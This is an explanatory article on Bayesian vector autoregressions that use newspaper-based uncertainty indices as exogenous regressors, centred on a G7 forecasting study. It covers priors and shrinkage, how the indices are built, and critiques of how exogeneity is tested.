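# Bayesian vector autoregressions with exogenous uncertainty regressors for macroeconomic forecasting

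## What the model is and why it needs a prior

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a set of equations for forecasting several time series together. Each series has its own equation, in which its current value depends on recent values of every series in the set, including itself. Economists have used VARs since the 1980s to forecast output, prices, unemployment and interest rates. A Bayesian VAR (BVAR) uses the same equations but starts with a prior, a probability distribution over their coefficients, and updates it with the data. Forecasters can also add outside variables that the model does not predict. In some recent work, the added variable is an index of economic, political or financial uncertainty, usually measured as the share of newspaper articles that use certain words.

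Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, fitted a model of this kind to each of the G7 economies and called it SZBVARx, for Sims-Zha Bayesian VAR with exogenous variables. It forecasts five monthly series per country: the unemployment rate, the real effective exchange rate (the currency's value against a basket of others, adjusted for relative prices), the three-month interbank interest rate, the oil price, and consumer price inflation over the past year. It also takes four uncertainty indices as exogenous inputs: each country's own economic policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk, plus US equity market volatility and US monetary policy uncertainty, which are the same for all seven countries. The data run from January 1995 to March 2024 (351 months).

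### The equation

$$y_t = \mu + \Phi_1 y_{t-1} + \Phi_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \Phi_p y_{t-p} + \Gamma x_t + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a column vector of the values of the five series in month $t$. These series are the $m = 5$ endogenous variables, and each has its own equation. The vector $\mu$ holds one intercept per equation. The lag length $p$ is the number of past months included in each equation. Each past month has its own 5 × 5 table of coefficients, from $\Phi_1$ for last month back to $\Phi_p$. For instance, the entry in the first row and third column of $\Phi_2$ is the weight on the interest rate of two months ago in the unemployment equation.

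The vector $x_t$ holds the $k = 4$ uncertainty indices. They are exogenous, meaning they enter the equations but have no equation of their own. The 5 × 4 matrix $\Gamma$ gives the effect of each index on each endogenous variable in the same month. The vector $u_t$ holds the five forecast errors, which are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The errors are uncorrelated over time but can be correlated with one another. For example, if oil prices are higher than forecast in a given month, inflation probably is too.

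For Canada, the model forecasts June unemployment as a constant, plus a weighted sum of the five series over the previous $p$ months, plus a weighted sum of June's four index values. To forecast July, the forecaster uses the June forecasts in place of June data, then repeats the step for August. A two-year forecast takes twenty-four such steps, and any error in the coefficients enters the calculation at each one.

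### Counting coefficients

Each equation has $1 + mp + k$ coefficients. With five variables, 12 monthly lags and four indices, that is 1 + 60 + 4 = 65 per equation, or 325 across all five. Cutting the lags to four months reduces the total to 125.

The model has 325 coefficients in all, but each equation has only 65 to estimate from its own 351 monthly observations. The first twelve months can serve only as lags, and Sengupta and colleagues hold back the last 24 to test the forecasts, which leaves 315 observations, fewer than five per coefficient. These observations are also not independent, since unemployment in May is nearly the same as in April. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, argued that economic forecasters are really trying to learn about the business cycle, and that the number of relevant cycles stays small however large the databases grow.

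Sims (1980) noted in *Macroeconomics and Reality* that if every variable may influence every other, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables. This is one reason to treat uncertainty as exogenous. Four exogenous indices add four coefficients to each equation. If the same indices had their own equations, with 12 monthly lags, the system would have nine variables, with 109 coefficients in each equation and 981 in all.

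Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients that fit the sample best. With 65 coefficients, some will fit coincidences. For example, if the oil price nine months earlier happened to move with unemployment in 2009, it gets a weight that improves the fit to the past but adds noise to the forecast. Litterman measured this effect on a US quarterly system with seven variables, six lags and 43 coefficients per equation, using data starting in 1948. He re-estimated the system every quarter from 1971 to 1975, each time forecasting one to eight quarters ahead, first by least squares and then with a prior. The table gives the typical error divided by that of a no-change forecast, averaged over the eight horizons. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the no-change forecast.

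| Variable | Least squares | With prior (tightness 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Real GNP growth | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Least squares forecasts were less accurate than the no-change forecast on five of the seven variables. Litterman picked the tightness of 0.2 after seeing these results, so the second column somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. But every tightness tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, beat least squares on every variable, so the improvement does not depend on choosing 0.2.

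### Prior, posterior and shrinkage

Forecasters have traditionally dealt with too many coefficients by leaving variables out. Litterman objected that this forces them either to include a variable and estimate its coefficient freely, as if they knew nothing about it, or to exclude the variable, as if they were certain its coefficient was zero. Most of economists' beliefs fall between these extremes. For example, the oil price nine months ago probably matters little for unemployment, but it might matter some.

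A prior is a way of writing that belief down. It is a probability distribution over the coefficients, fixed before looking at the data, with a centre (the best guess) and a spread (how far off the guess could be). Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible set of coefficients, and the result is the posterior, the revised distribution. For forecasting there is one more step. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, define the predictive distribution as the average of the model's forecasts over the posterior,

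$$p(y_{T+1} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(y_{T+1} \mid \theta, \text{data})\; p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the unknown parameters and $T$ for the last month of data. The spread of this distribution includes the doubt about the coefficients as well as the shocks still to come.

Shrinkage is what the prior does to an estimate, and a single coefficient is enough to see it. Suppose least squares gives an estimate $\hat b$ with standard error $s$, and the prior is normal with mean $b_0$ and standard deviation $v$. The posterior mean is then

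$$\frac{\hat b / s^2 + b_0 / v^2}{1/s^2 + 1/v^2},$$

an average of the two in which each counts in proportion to its precision. Say the estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, and the prior is centred on zero with standard deviation 0.10. The posterior mean is 0.06. If the standard error were 0.02, the data would be strong enough to outweigh the prior, and the posterior mean would be 0.29. A tighter prior (a smaller $v$) shrinks harder. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, describe the two limits for a whole VAR: at zero tightness parameter the posterior equals the prior and the data have no influence, and at infinity the estimates are those of least squares.

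In Litterman's simulations with few, noisy observations, a Bayesian estimate beat every least-squares alternative even when its prior variance was four times too large. He generated artificial data in which the outcome depended on six variables of declining importance, and repeated the exercise 3,000 times. With 13 noisy observations, least squares on all six variables had a mean squared error of 4.23 in its coefficients, and keeping only the most important variable reduced this to 0.90. The Bayesian estimate, which used all six, had an error of 0.62, or 0.81 with the oversized prior variance. With 31 observations and almost no noise, least squares on all six variables and the Bayesian estimate tied at 0.01. The set-up favours the Bayesian method, as Litterman admitted, because the true coefficients were drawn from the same distribution that served as the prior.

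### Why shrink toward a random walk

The usual centre for the prior in a macroeconomic VAR is a random walk, in which each variable equals its own last value plus a constant and an unpredictable change:

$$y_t = \mu + y_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The prior mean is one for the coefficient on each variable's own first lag and zero for the coefficients on all other lags. This choice is used because macroeconomic series are persistent and the no-change forecast is hard to beat, as the table above shows. It isn't derived from economic theory. When the data add little information, a BVAR with this prior forecasts something close to the latest value, which is reasonable. The same VAR estimated by least squares has no such default.

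The G7 series mostly fit the description. Sengupta and colleagues ran a standard stationarity test on the 28 country series and the oil price, and it classed 26 of the 29 as non-stationary, meaning roughly that they wander without returning to a fixed level or trend. The exceptions are the inflation rates of the United States, France and Italy. A prior mean of one on the first own lag is too high for a series that returns to its average. Bańbura and colleagues centre the prior for such variables on zero instead, and Litterman suggested a value below one for growth rates. Litterman also expected reasonable choices to give similar results, because the data are more informative about this coefficient than about any other.

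### From Sims to large BVARs

The method grew out of a dispute over the large forecasting models of the 1970s, which had hundreds of equations. Sims argued in 1980 that economic theory did not support the modelers' choices of which variables to leave out of each equation. He also objected to how they chose exogenous variables. One leading model of the US economy classed over 90 variables as strictly exogenous, many of them "exogenous by default", in Sims's phrase, because explaining them would have been a lot of work. Sims proposed estimating reduced forms (the forecasting version of a model, with no causal claims attached to its equations) in which every variable is endogenous. He demonstrated this with a six-variable quarterly VAR with four lags, which already had 144 lag coefficients. Larger systems would need some further restriction, and Sims thought it worth trying to develop a Bayesian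 one.

Litterman, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, developed what economists call the Minnesota prior. It centres each variable on a random walk and shrinks the coefficients on other variables and distant lags more tightly toward zero. From May 1980 Litterman published monthly forecasts from a six-variable BVAR with this prior, without judgmental adjustment. The first forecast was that US unemployment would rise from 6.1 percent to above 11 percent by the end of 1982, while three commercial services expected a peak of 7.5 to 8.2 percent. Unemployment passed 10 percent in autumn 1982. Over the five years to 1985, the BVAR's typical error for real GNP a year ahead was 1.8 percent, against 2.5 percent for the best of the three services.

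The model forecast inflation badly. Its error for the price level two years ahead was 8.0 percent, compared with about 4.2 percent for the forecasting services, and it kept projecting accelerating inflation while inflation was falling. Litterman later found that adding the dollar's exchange value and a measure of stock prices would have cut the one-year error on prices by 32 percent, but he refused to count this in the model's favour because he had chosen the two variables with hindsight. The same caution applies to uncertainty indices, because economists devised several of them after 2015 and then calculated them back over the decades that forecasters now use for testing.

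Litterman estimated one equation at a time, which took little computation but did not give a proper posterior for the whole system. Sims and Zha (1998) wrote in *Bayesian methods for dynamic multivariate models* that they knew of no BVAR study that presented error bands based on the posterior. They rewrote the prior so that the calculation for a 20-variable, six-lag model splits into twenty problems of 121 coefficients each instead of one problem of 2,420, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 400. SZBVARx extends this prior.

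Most users still kept their models small. Bańbura and colleagues showed in 2010 that large models also forecast well if the prior is tightened as variables are added. They compared US monthly models of 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables, each with thirteen lags and estimated on ten years of data at a time. The largest has 1,704 coefficients per equation and only 120 months of data, so least squares cannot estimate it. With the prior, it forecast better than the 3- and 7-variable models but little better than the 20-variable one. Aptech, a statistical software company, repeated the exercise in *Replication* with US data up to January 2026, and accuracy again held up as the model grew from 3 variables to 68.

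### Why add uncertainty, and what the coefficients mean

A BVAR can absorb 131 series, so a forecaster might ask what four newspaper indices could add. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the indices may contain information that past values of the five macroeconomic series lack. Firms that cannot judge the outlook put off hiring and investment, and investors move money across borders, so a rise in uncertainty may show up in the newspapers before it shows up in unemployment or the exchange rate. This is plausible, and a forecaster can test it by comparing the accuracy of the model's forecasts with and without the indices.

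Uncertainty can help forecast unemployment without causing it. Suppose a large bank fails, newspapers write more about uncertainty, and unemployment starts to rise. The entry in $\Gamma$ that links the two will be positive and will help the forecast. But it gives no reason to think that less uncertainty in the newspapers would have saved any jobs, since the bank failure may have caused both. Sims argued that forecasting does not ordinarily need causal structure, and that even false restrictions can improve a model's forecasts. Causal questions are harder. In Sims's example of a sales tax, a reduced form can predict the effect of changing the tax if it has varied in the past for reasons unrelated to the market, but if there has never been a tax, the forecaster needs separate estimates of supply and demand.

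Sengupta and colleagues forecast the economy and estimate its response to an uncertainty shock in the same article, but they use separate methods. They estimate the response with local projections, which regress the future value of each series directly on today's uncertainty, one horizon at a time. They let the response differ between periods of high and low interest rates, and find that in Canada, inflation rises after an uncertainty shock when rates are high and falls when rates are low. The forecasting equation has a single $\Gamma$ for all months, so it cannot reproduce that reversal, and the forecasts do not use the estimated responses.

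They also describe uncertainty as an "autonomous and structural driver" of the G7 economies, but the equation can't support that claim. By Sims's reasoning, the coefficients in $\Gamma$ would measure causal effects only if the indices moved for reasons unrelated to the economy. Articles about economic uncertainty become more common in a recession partly because of the recession itself.

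## Choosing the uncertainty indices and deciding whether they are exogenous

How closely an uncertainty index follows the economy depends partly on the words used to build it. The four indices in the G7 study all come from newspaper archives, and researchers build them in much the same way. They count the articles each month that contain certain words, divide by a larger number of articles, and rescale the result. The words and the divisor differ between indices, and so does the case for treating each index as exogenous.

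### How researchers build the four indices

Economic policy uncertainty (EPU) is the oldest of the four. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) count the articles in ten leading US newspapers that contain a term from each of three groups. Their 2013 slides for *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* list the groups as "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; "economic" or "economy"; and a policy term ("regulation", "Federal Reserve", "deficit", "Congress", "legislation" or "White House"). They divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it printed that month, put the newspapers on a common scale, average them, and set the mean for 1985–2009 to 100. A value of 200 means, roughly, that such articles were twice as common as in an average month of those years. Another version of the US index adds expiring tax provisions and disagreement among forecasters, so users should check which one they have downloaded.

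Human readers read 12,000 articles to check the method, and the index jumps as expected around events such as close presidential elections, the failure of Lehman Brothers and the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. But it counts only articles containing "economic" or "economy". Newspapers print more of these in a recession, and some will mention Congress and uncertainty even if policy has not become harder to predict.

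The geopolitical risk (GPR) index uses the most careful search. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, count articles about wars, terrorism and tension between states, including threats that came to nothing. Searching for "war" alone would also pick up film reviews and price wars, so in most of their eight categories a topic word such as "war" or "terrorist" must appear within two words of a second word such as "threat", "risk" or "began". They also drop articles containing words like "movie", "anniversary" or "real estate", which often marked false matches. They search ten newspapers (six American, three British, one Canadian), about 30,000 articles a month. The index is the share of matching articles, scaled to average 100 over 1985–2019. It has a correlation of 0.86 with an index they made by scoring 44,000 front pages of the *New York Times* by hand.

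The G7 study uses the country versions of this index, which are cruder. Caldara and Iacoviello take three US newspapers and count the geopolitical articles that also name the country, its capital or its main city. The Japanese index counts those that name "Japan" or "Tokyo", so it measures American newspaper coverage of risks involving Japan, which may differ from the risks that worry Japanese firms.

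Husted, Rogers and Sun (2017), in *Monetary Policy Uncertainty*, build an index of US monetary policy uncertainty (MPU) by counting newspaper articles that combine "uncertain" or "uncertainty" with a term for monetary policy or interest rates and a term for the Federal Reserve. They divide by the number of articles that mention the Federal Reserve, not by all articles, so the index does not rise merely because the central bank is in the news. They then scale each newspaper's series to the same standard deviation, add the series up and set the mean to 100. An index based on human readers' coding of 6,000 articles has a correlation of 0.84 with the automatic one. Only about a tenth of the articles the readers judged relevant concern the consequences of the Fed's actions, and the rest concern what it will do.

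The MPU index is based on only about fifty matching articles a month, or 0.17 percent of the roughly 30,000 that the three newspapers print. Chance alone would typically move this count by seven articles, or 14 percent, even if uncertainty did not change. This kind of noise biases the index's estimated coefficient toward zero.

Baker, Bloom, Davis and Kost introduced the US equity market volatility (EMV) index in *Policy News and Stock Market Volatility* (2019). They search eleven US newspapers for articles that contain a word for the economy, a word for the stock market, and a word such as "volatile", "uncertain" or "risk". They scale the series to have the same mean as the VIX, so a value of 20 is comparable to a VIX of 20. Sengupta and colleagues call the index forward-looking, but it may be less so than they suggest, since articles about volatility often report a fall in share prices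 that has already happened.

### Two measures that do not count words

The VIX measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500 share index over the next thirty days. It is available immediately and needs no auditing. Husted and colleagues point out that market measures reflect only the people who trade, and can rise because investors have become more averse to risk, even when uncertainty has not changed. Caldara and Iacoviello compared the geopolitical risk (GPR) index with an older version of the VIX. Both rose around the Gulf War in 1990–91 and after the attacks of September 2001, but otherwise they differ a good deal. The GPR index does not move in financial crises, and the VIX did not rise when Russia annexed Crimea.

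Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng take another route in *Measuring Uncertainty* (2015). For them uncertainty is high when the economy is hard to forecast, whatever people write or pay. The uncertainty of series $j$ at horizon $h$ is the expected size of the forecast error,

$$\mathcal{U}_{j,t}(h)=\sqrt{E\Big[\big(y_{j,t+h}-E[y_{j,t+h}\mid I_t]\big)^2\;\Big|\;I_t\Big]},$$

where $I_t$ is the information available in month $t$. They forecast each of 132 monthly US macroeconomic series with a model that draws on hundreds of predictors, estimate how the variance of the errors changes over time, and average the square roots. The resulting measure has far fewer peaks than the VIX or EPU. The three large ones fall in the recessions of 1973–75, 1981–82 and 2007–09.

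This definition of uncertainty is hard to fault, but the measure is awkward to use as an exogenous regressor. It is computed from macroeconomic releases, so it is available only after a delay, and its past values are re-estimated with each update. It is also difficult to argue that output, employment and prices, the kind of variables a VAR forecasts, have no influence on a measure derived from them. The newspaper indices are at least built from separate data.

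### Preparing the series

Taking logs matters most for the indices with extreme months. Sengupta and colleagues take logs of EPU and leave the other three as they are. They describe natural logs, but their summary table fits base-10 logs, since the US mean of 2.07 corresponds to an index of about 117 in base 10 and 8 with natural logs. Switching from natural to base-10 logs only multiplies the coefficient by 2.3, but a regressor's units also affect how strongly a prior shrinks its coefficient.

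The table lists the four series in the US model. The last column shows the distance from the mean to the highest monthly value, in standard deviations.

| Index | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest month | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPU (base-10 log) | 2.07 | 0.18 | 2.70 | 3.5 |
| GPR (percent of articles) | 2.28 | 1.29 | 13.23 | 8.5 |
| EMV | 21.18 | 8.02 | 69.83 | 6.1 |
| MPU | 90.62 | 58.69 | 407.94 | 5.4 |

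The study logs the policy index but leaves the geopolitical one, which has by far the largest spikes, in raw form. The other six countries show the same pattern, with the highest monthly GPR value 5.7 to 9.4 standard deviations above the mean. A regression on such a series depends heavily on a few months. Caldara and Iacoviello use the log of the index in their own VAR. The log-scale charts on their website use $\log(1+\text{GPR})$, which avoids the log of zero but compresses the spikes in the country series less, because their values are mostly well below one. No country series in the G7 sample contains a zero, so an ordinary log would work.

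The indices can also have breaks, trends and seasonal patterns. Caldara and Iacoviello find a break in the mean of the GPR index in September 2001, after which newspaper coverage of terrorism stayed higher. A sample that starts in January 1995 has 80 months before the break. If the model has one intercept for the whole period, the coefficient on GPR can pick up anything else that changed around 2001, such as the level of interest rates. In Sengupta and colleagues' tests, EPU is non-stationary in every country but Japan and seasonal in five countries, and EMV is also seasonal. The forecasting equation has no seasonal terms, so a forecaster should seasonally adjust these series first or add monthly dummies.

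Choosing between national and US series partly means choosing which country's newspapers to rely on. The G7 study had alternatives to the US series for monetary policy, since *Measuring Cross Country Monetary Policy Uncertainty* (Husted, Rogers and Sun, 2016) extended the authors' index to Canada, the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom. Using the US series everywhere is defensible because Federal Reserve decisions move interest rates and exchange rates around the world. But it means the model for Germany has no measure of uncertainty about the European Central Bank, which sets Germany's short-term rate.

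National series also create more chances for mistakes. In the G7 study's tables, the EPU rows for the United Kingdom and Italy are identical in every column, from the minimum to the outlier count. Indices built from two countries' newspapers would not match in every statistic, so the tables, and possibly the models, use one country's series twice.

The four indices overlap. An article that attributes economic uncertainty to the Federal Reserve's indecision about interest rates counts toward both EPU and MPU, and if it mentions volatile share prices it may count toward EMV as well. An index can also respond to events outside its subject. The MPU index spikes at the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which was related to monetary policy only because the Fed decided to wait and see. When two regressors move together, the data give little information about their separate coefficients. This harms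 interpretation more than forecasts, because the sum of the two effects may still be well estimated. A large coefficient on one index and a small one on another should therefore not be read as a ranking of the two kinds of uncertainty.

Newspaper indices have the advantage of being available sooner than inflation and unemployment data, which statistical offices take weeks to publish. Caldara and Iacoviello update the monthly GPR file at the beginning of the following month, so a forecaster in early November can put October's index into the equation before October's unemployment rate is published.

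The latest values are not final, however. On the data page, Caldara and Iacoviello warn that some newspapers reach the search database late and that removing duplicate articles can change the values for older months. They also changed the search terms in 2021. For the MPU index, the web page *Monetary Policy Uncertainty Index* lists the *Financial Times* where the 2017 paper had the *New York Times*. The MPU index is scaled to a mean of 100 over the whole sample, so every extension of the sample rescales past values. EPU and GPR avoid this by using a fixed base period.

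A fair test of forecasts made in 2015, for example, would use the index as it stood in 2015. Caldara and Iacoviello archive old versions of the data, which makes this possible for recent years. Sengupta and colleagues leave a real-time test that accounts for publication lags and revisions to future work.

### When an index leaves its old range

A linear model assigns the same effect to each additional unit of an index, however high the index already is. This matters after 2024 because the G7 sample ends in March 2024, and US policy uncertainty rose above every earlier month outside the pandemic when the US government announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. There has been major geopolitical news too. The GPR file runs to autumn 2026, and the first step is to compare its latest months with the highest month in the estimation sample.

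Taking the log of an uncertainty index reduces the effect of extreme values on the forecast. In the G7 sample, the US policy index has a median of about 112, an upper quartile of 162 and a maximum of 501. Suppose it now rises to 750. In levels, the move from the old maximum to the new one changes the forecast five times as much as a move from the median to the upper quartile. In logs, it changes the forecast 1.1 times as much. The study does not log the geopolitical index, so a move from that index's median to its maximum changes the forecast nineteen times as much as a move from its median to its upper quartile. In logs, it would change the forecast seven times as much.

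When uncertainty is already high, firms may stop reacting to further increases, since they can only postpone an investment once, or they may panic and react more strongly. The sample has too few extreme months to show which is true, and most of them come from September 2001, the financial crisis and the pandemic, when other shocks also hit the economy. The cautious choice is to take logs of the index and compare the forecast with one that caps the index at its previous maximum. If the two differ a lot, the forecast depends on extrapolation.

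### What "exogenous" has to mean

So far exogenous has meant only that an index has no equation of its own. That is a decision by the modeler. Whether the decision does harm depends on properties of the data, which Engle, Hendry and Richard defined in *Exogeneity* (1983). Any joint model of the macroeconomic variables $y_t$ and the indices $x_t$ splits into two factors,

$$f(y_t, x_t \mid D_{t-1}) = f(y_t \mid x_t, D_{t-1};\,\theta_1)\; f(x_t \mid D_{t-1};\,\theta_2),$$

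where $D_{t-1}$ is everything observed up to the previous month. The first factor is the forecasting equation with $\Gamma x_t$ in it. The second would be the equations for the indices, which the G7 model leaves out.

The indices are weakly exogenous if the forecaster needs only $\theta_1$ and the values of $\theta_2$ put no restriction on it. Estimating the first factor alone then loses no information. This requirement is mild for forecasting, and a VAR with normal errors and unrestricted coefficients meets it automatically because $y_t$ can always be regressed on $x_t$ and the past. The requirement is harder to meet when $\Gamma$ is interpreted as the effect of uncertainty on the economy, since a bank failure can move both in the same month.

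Strong exogeneity adds a condition on the second factor. Given the index's own past, the past of the macroeconomic variables must not help to predict it:

$$f(x_t \mid X_{t-1}, Y_{t-1}) = f(x_t \mid X_{t-1}).$$

Economists express the same condition by saying that $y$ does not Granger-cause $x$. Despite the name, Granger causality concerns prediction only.

Forecasts several months ahead need the strong version. A small made-up example shows why. Let $y$ be unemployment and $x$ an uncertainty index, both measured as deviations from their averages, and suppose

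$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad x_t = 0.7\,x_{t-1} + 0.1\,y_{t-1} + v_t.$$

Suppose unemployment is one point above average and the uncertainty index is at its average. One forecaster uses the correct equations for both unemployment and the index. Another uses the correct unemployment equation but treats the index as exogenous and assumes that it stays at its average. Their one-month forecasts are nearly the same, with unemployment 0.92 and 0.90 points above average. Their twelve-month forecasts are 0.60 and 0.28. The second forecast is lower because it leaves out the feedback between the two variables, in which high unemployment slowly raises the index and the higher index keeps unemployment high.

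The usual test is to regress each index on its own lags and on lags of the macroeconomic variables, and to check whether the coefficients on the macroeconomic lags are jointly zero. The G7 study would need 28 such regressions, for four indices in each of seven countries, and at the 10 percent level about three would reject by chance. A failure to reject does not show that the feedback is small enough to ignore. In the example, the feedback coefficient of 0.1 would not be significant with a standard error of 0.08, but ignoring it would still halve the forecast. It therefore makes sense to look at the size of the feedback over the full forecast horizon as well as the p-value.

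### Whether uncertainty leads the economy or follows it

The evidence for exogeneity is strongest for geopolitical risk. Caldara and Iacoviello regressed the log of the aggregate index on US industrial production, employment, the oil price, share returns, the two-year interest rate, the VIX and EPU, and found that none of these groups of variables Granger-causes it. One would expect this, since governments rarely start wars in response to short-term changes in the US economy. The test used only the aggregate index and US data, so it does not cover the country series in the G7 study, but it would be surprising if those behaved very differently.

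Monetary policy uncertainty is the hardest index to treat as exogenous, at least in the US model. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates in response to inflation and unemployment, which are both in the VAR. People are unsure about its next step when those numbers point in different directions or when rates are about to turn. Husted and colleagues find peaks before the meeting of October 2015, when markets were waiting for the Fed to raise its rate from the near-zero level it had held since 2008, and during the "taper tantrum" of 2013, when the Fed signalled that it would buy fewer bonds. Both episodes depended on how far the economy had recovered. For Italy the direct feedback must be tiny, because the Federal Reserve pays little attention to Italian unemployment. Yet Italian unemployment may still help to predict the index, because Italian unemployment moves with the world economy. Strong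 exogeneity would then fail too, since it requires that Italian unemployment not help to predict the index, even if it has no causal effect on it.

The evidence on whether policy uncertainty is exogenous is mixed. In the working paper version of *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2015) found that unexpected rises in their economic policy uncertainty (EPU) index foreshadow declines in investment, output and employment in the United States and across a panel of twelve large economies. That makes the index a useful predictor, but it doesn't rule out feedback from the economy to policy uncertainty. There is good reason to expect some, because recessions bring emergency budgets and unconventional monetary policy, and people argue about both.

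In *Uncertainty and Business Cycles* (2021), Ludvigson, Ma and Ng study whether uncertainty is exogenous. They estimate a small monthly system for the United States in which real activity, macroeconomic uncertainty and financial uncertainty can all affect each other within the month. The data alone cannot separate the three kinds of shock, so they keep only the solutions whose shocks are plausible in known episodes, for instance those with a large financial uncertainty shock in the crash of October 1987 or the crisis of 2008. They conclude that the sharp rise of macroeconomic uncertainty in recessions is often a response to falling output, whereas financial uncertainty is a likely source of economic fluctuations.

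The result applies to the G7 indices only by analogy, because the two measures it is based on are of the Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng type and contain no newspaper counts. It favours EMV, the index closest to financial uncertainty. But a source of shocks can still respond to the economy afterwards. Share prices fall in recessions, for example, and newspapers report the falls. So even for EMV, the result supports using the index as a predictor more than leaving out its equation.

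### The G7 study's case for exogeneity

Sengupta and colleagues describe the indices as "truly exogenous drivers" and offer three kinds of evidence. None of it tests strong exogeneity.

Sengupta and colleagues begin with Wu-Hausman tests. The test estimates an equation twice, by least squares and with instruments (outside variables that affect the regressors but not the errors). If the regressors are exogenous, the two estimates should agree, so a large gap is evidence against exogeneity. They apply the test to the five macroeconomic variables of each country and reject exogeneity at the 10 percent level in all seven countries. Germany has the largest statistic, 35.9, and Japan the smallest, 2.06, with a p-value of 0.085. The results depend on the instruments, which the main text does not name.

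Taken at face value, the tests show that unemployment, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and the oil price affect one another, which is a reason to model them jointly. Sengupta and colleagues also say that the tests support using the indices as external drivers, but the tests did not include the indices, and finding that five variables are endogenous is not evidence that the four indices are exogenous.

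The second kind of evidence is wavelet coherence. A wavelet transform breaks a series into cycles of different lengths and measures how strong each is at each date. Coherence measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the cycles of two series move together around a given date, and the phase shows which series turns first. Sengupta and colleagues compute it for every pair of index and macroeconomic variable, using data up to March 2022 to keep the 24 test months out of the analysis. They judge significance with 1,000 simulations and correct for the large number of points they examine.

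For Canada, coherence is strongest at cycles of several quarters to several years and clusters around 2008–09 and 2020–21. The index often turns first. The authors describe the method as a "descriptive time-frequency diagnostic", not a structural test of causality, but a few paragraphs later they write that regions in which "uncertainty drives macroeconomic variables" justify treating the indices as exogenous. The first description is correct, so the coherence results do not justify that treatment.

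An index that leads unemployment can also respond to it, as in the example above. Coherence between two series may also come from a third factor that drives both. The direction of a lead is also ambiguous in a cycle. If the index peaks, unemployment peaks a year later, and the index reaches its low a year after that, uncertainty may have raised unemployment. But the same pattern fits equally well with high unemployment leading governments and central banks to act, after which uncertainty falls. Wavelets also use data from both sides of each date, so a forecaster at the time could not have seen the lead that the map shows. A pattern that comes mostly from the financial crisis and the pandemic amounts to two observations, even if it is statistically significant.

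The impulse responses are the third kind. They come from the local projections mentioned earlier, which estimate

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_h x_t + \text{lags of } y \text{ and } x + e_{t+h}$$

separately for each horizon $h$, here up to 24 months, and $\beta_h$ is the response after $h$ months. The coefficients change smoothly between high and low interest rates, and the equation includes six lags of the macroeconomic variables and four of the indices. In the United States, when rates are high, unemployment responds most to policy uncertainty in month 14. In France the peak comes in months 18 to 20.

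These estimates assume exogeneity, so they are not evidence for it. $\beta_h$ measures the effect of uncertainty only if the part of $x_t$ that the lags do not explain is unrelated to other shocks in the same month. There are also 280 response curves (four indices, five variables, two regimes and seven countries), each with 24 horizons, so with 95 percent bands many points will look significant by chance.

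Still, if the delays are real, they matter for the choice of forecasting equation. SZBVARx includes only the same-month value of each index, so an effect that peaks after fourteen months has to reach unemployment through the lags of the other macroeconomic variables. Adding a few lags of each index would make it possible to estimate a delay directly, but each extra month would add four coefficients to every equation.

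### Giving the indices their own equations

The alternative is to put the indices into $y_t$ and forecast them with everything else. The economists who built three of the four indices did this. Baker and colleagues used a panel VAR, and Husted and colleagues added the MPU index to a standard monetary VAR. Caldara and Iacoviello estimated a VAR with eight variables and two quarterly lags on data from 1986 to 2019. They placed the geopolitical index first, so other variables can affect it only from the next quarter. They estimate that after a shock of two standard deviations, the index stays high for nearly two years, business investment falls by 1.5 percent after about a year, and hours worked fall by 0.6 percent. They defend the ordering with their Granger tests, but they still estimate how the index responds to the other variables in later quarters.

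The joint model has more coefficients to estimate, and how many more depends on the lag length. The table compares a model with five macroeconomic variables and four exogenous indices to a model with nine endogenous variables.

| Lags | Exogenous indices: per equation | In total | Joint VAR: per equation | In total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 25 | 125 | 37 | 333 |
| 12 | 65 | 325 | 109 | 981 |

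Treating the uncertainty indices as exogenous removes many coefficients from a model with twelve lags. But Sengupta and colleagues chose lag lengths from one to four, and with one lag each equation has the same number of coefficients either way. Shrinkage is designed to handle the extra coefficients at longer lags, and Bańbura and colleagues used it to estimate Bayesian VARs with far more than nine variables.

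The joint VAR assumes normal errors for the indices as well. This assumption is poor for a series like Canadian geopolitical risk, whose highest month lies more than nine standard deviations above its mean. Taking logs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The exogenous version avoids it because it makes no assumption about the distribution of $x_t$.

In return, the joint VAR forecasts the indices itself, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume their values for the next 24 months. Any feedback from the macroeconomic variables to the indices enters at each step. The predictive distribution also includes the chance that uncertainty rises or falls, which an assumed path leaves out and which mainly affects the width of the intervals. If October's indices are known before October's unemployment rate, the forecaster can still use them through the estimated correlation between the errors of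 the indices and unemployment.

As an intermediate approach, a forecaster can write separate equations for the indices that contain only their own lags. This imposes strong exogeneity but still produces a forecast distribution for the indices. With four lags, the model has 193 coefficients, compared with 333 in the full joint VAR. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the macroeconomic lags in the index equations and use the prior to shrink their coefficients toward zero, following Litterman's argument against all-or-nothing exclusions. This is awkward with the standard conjugate prior, which treats all equations alike.

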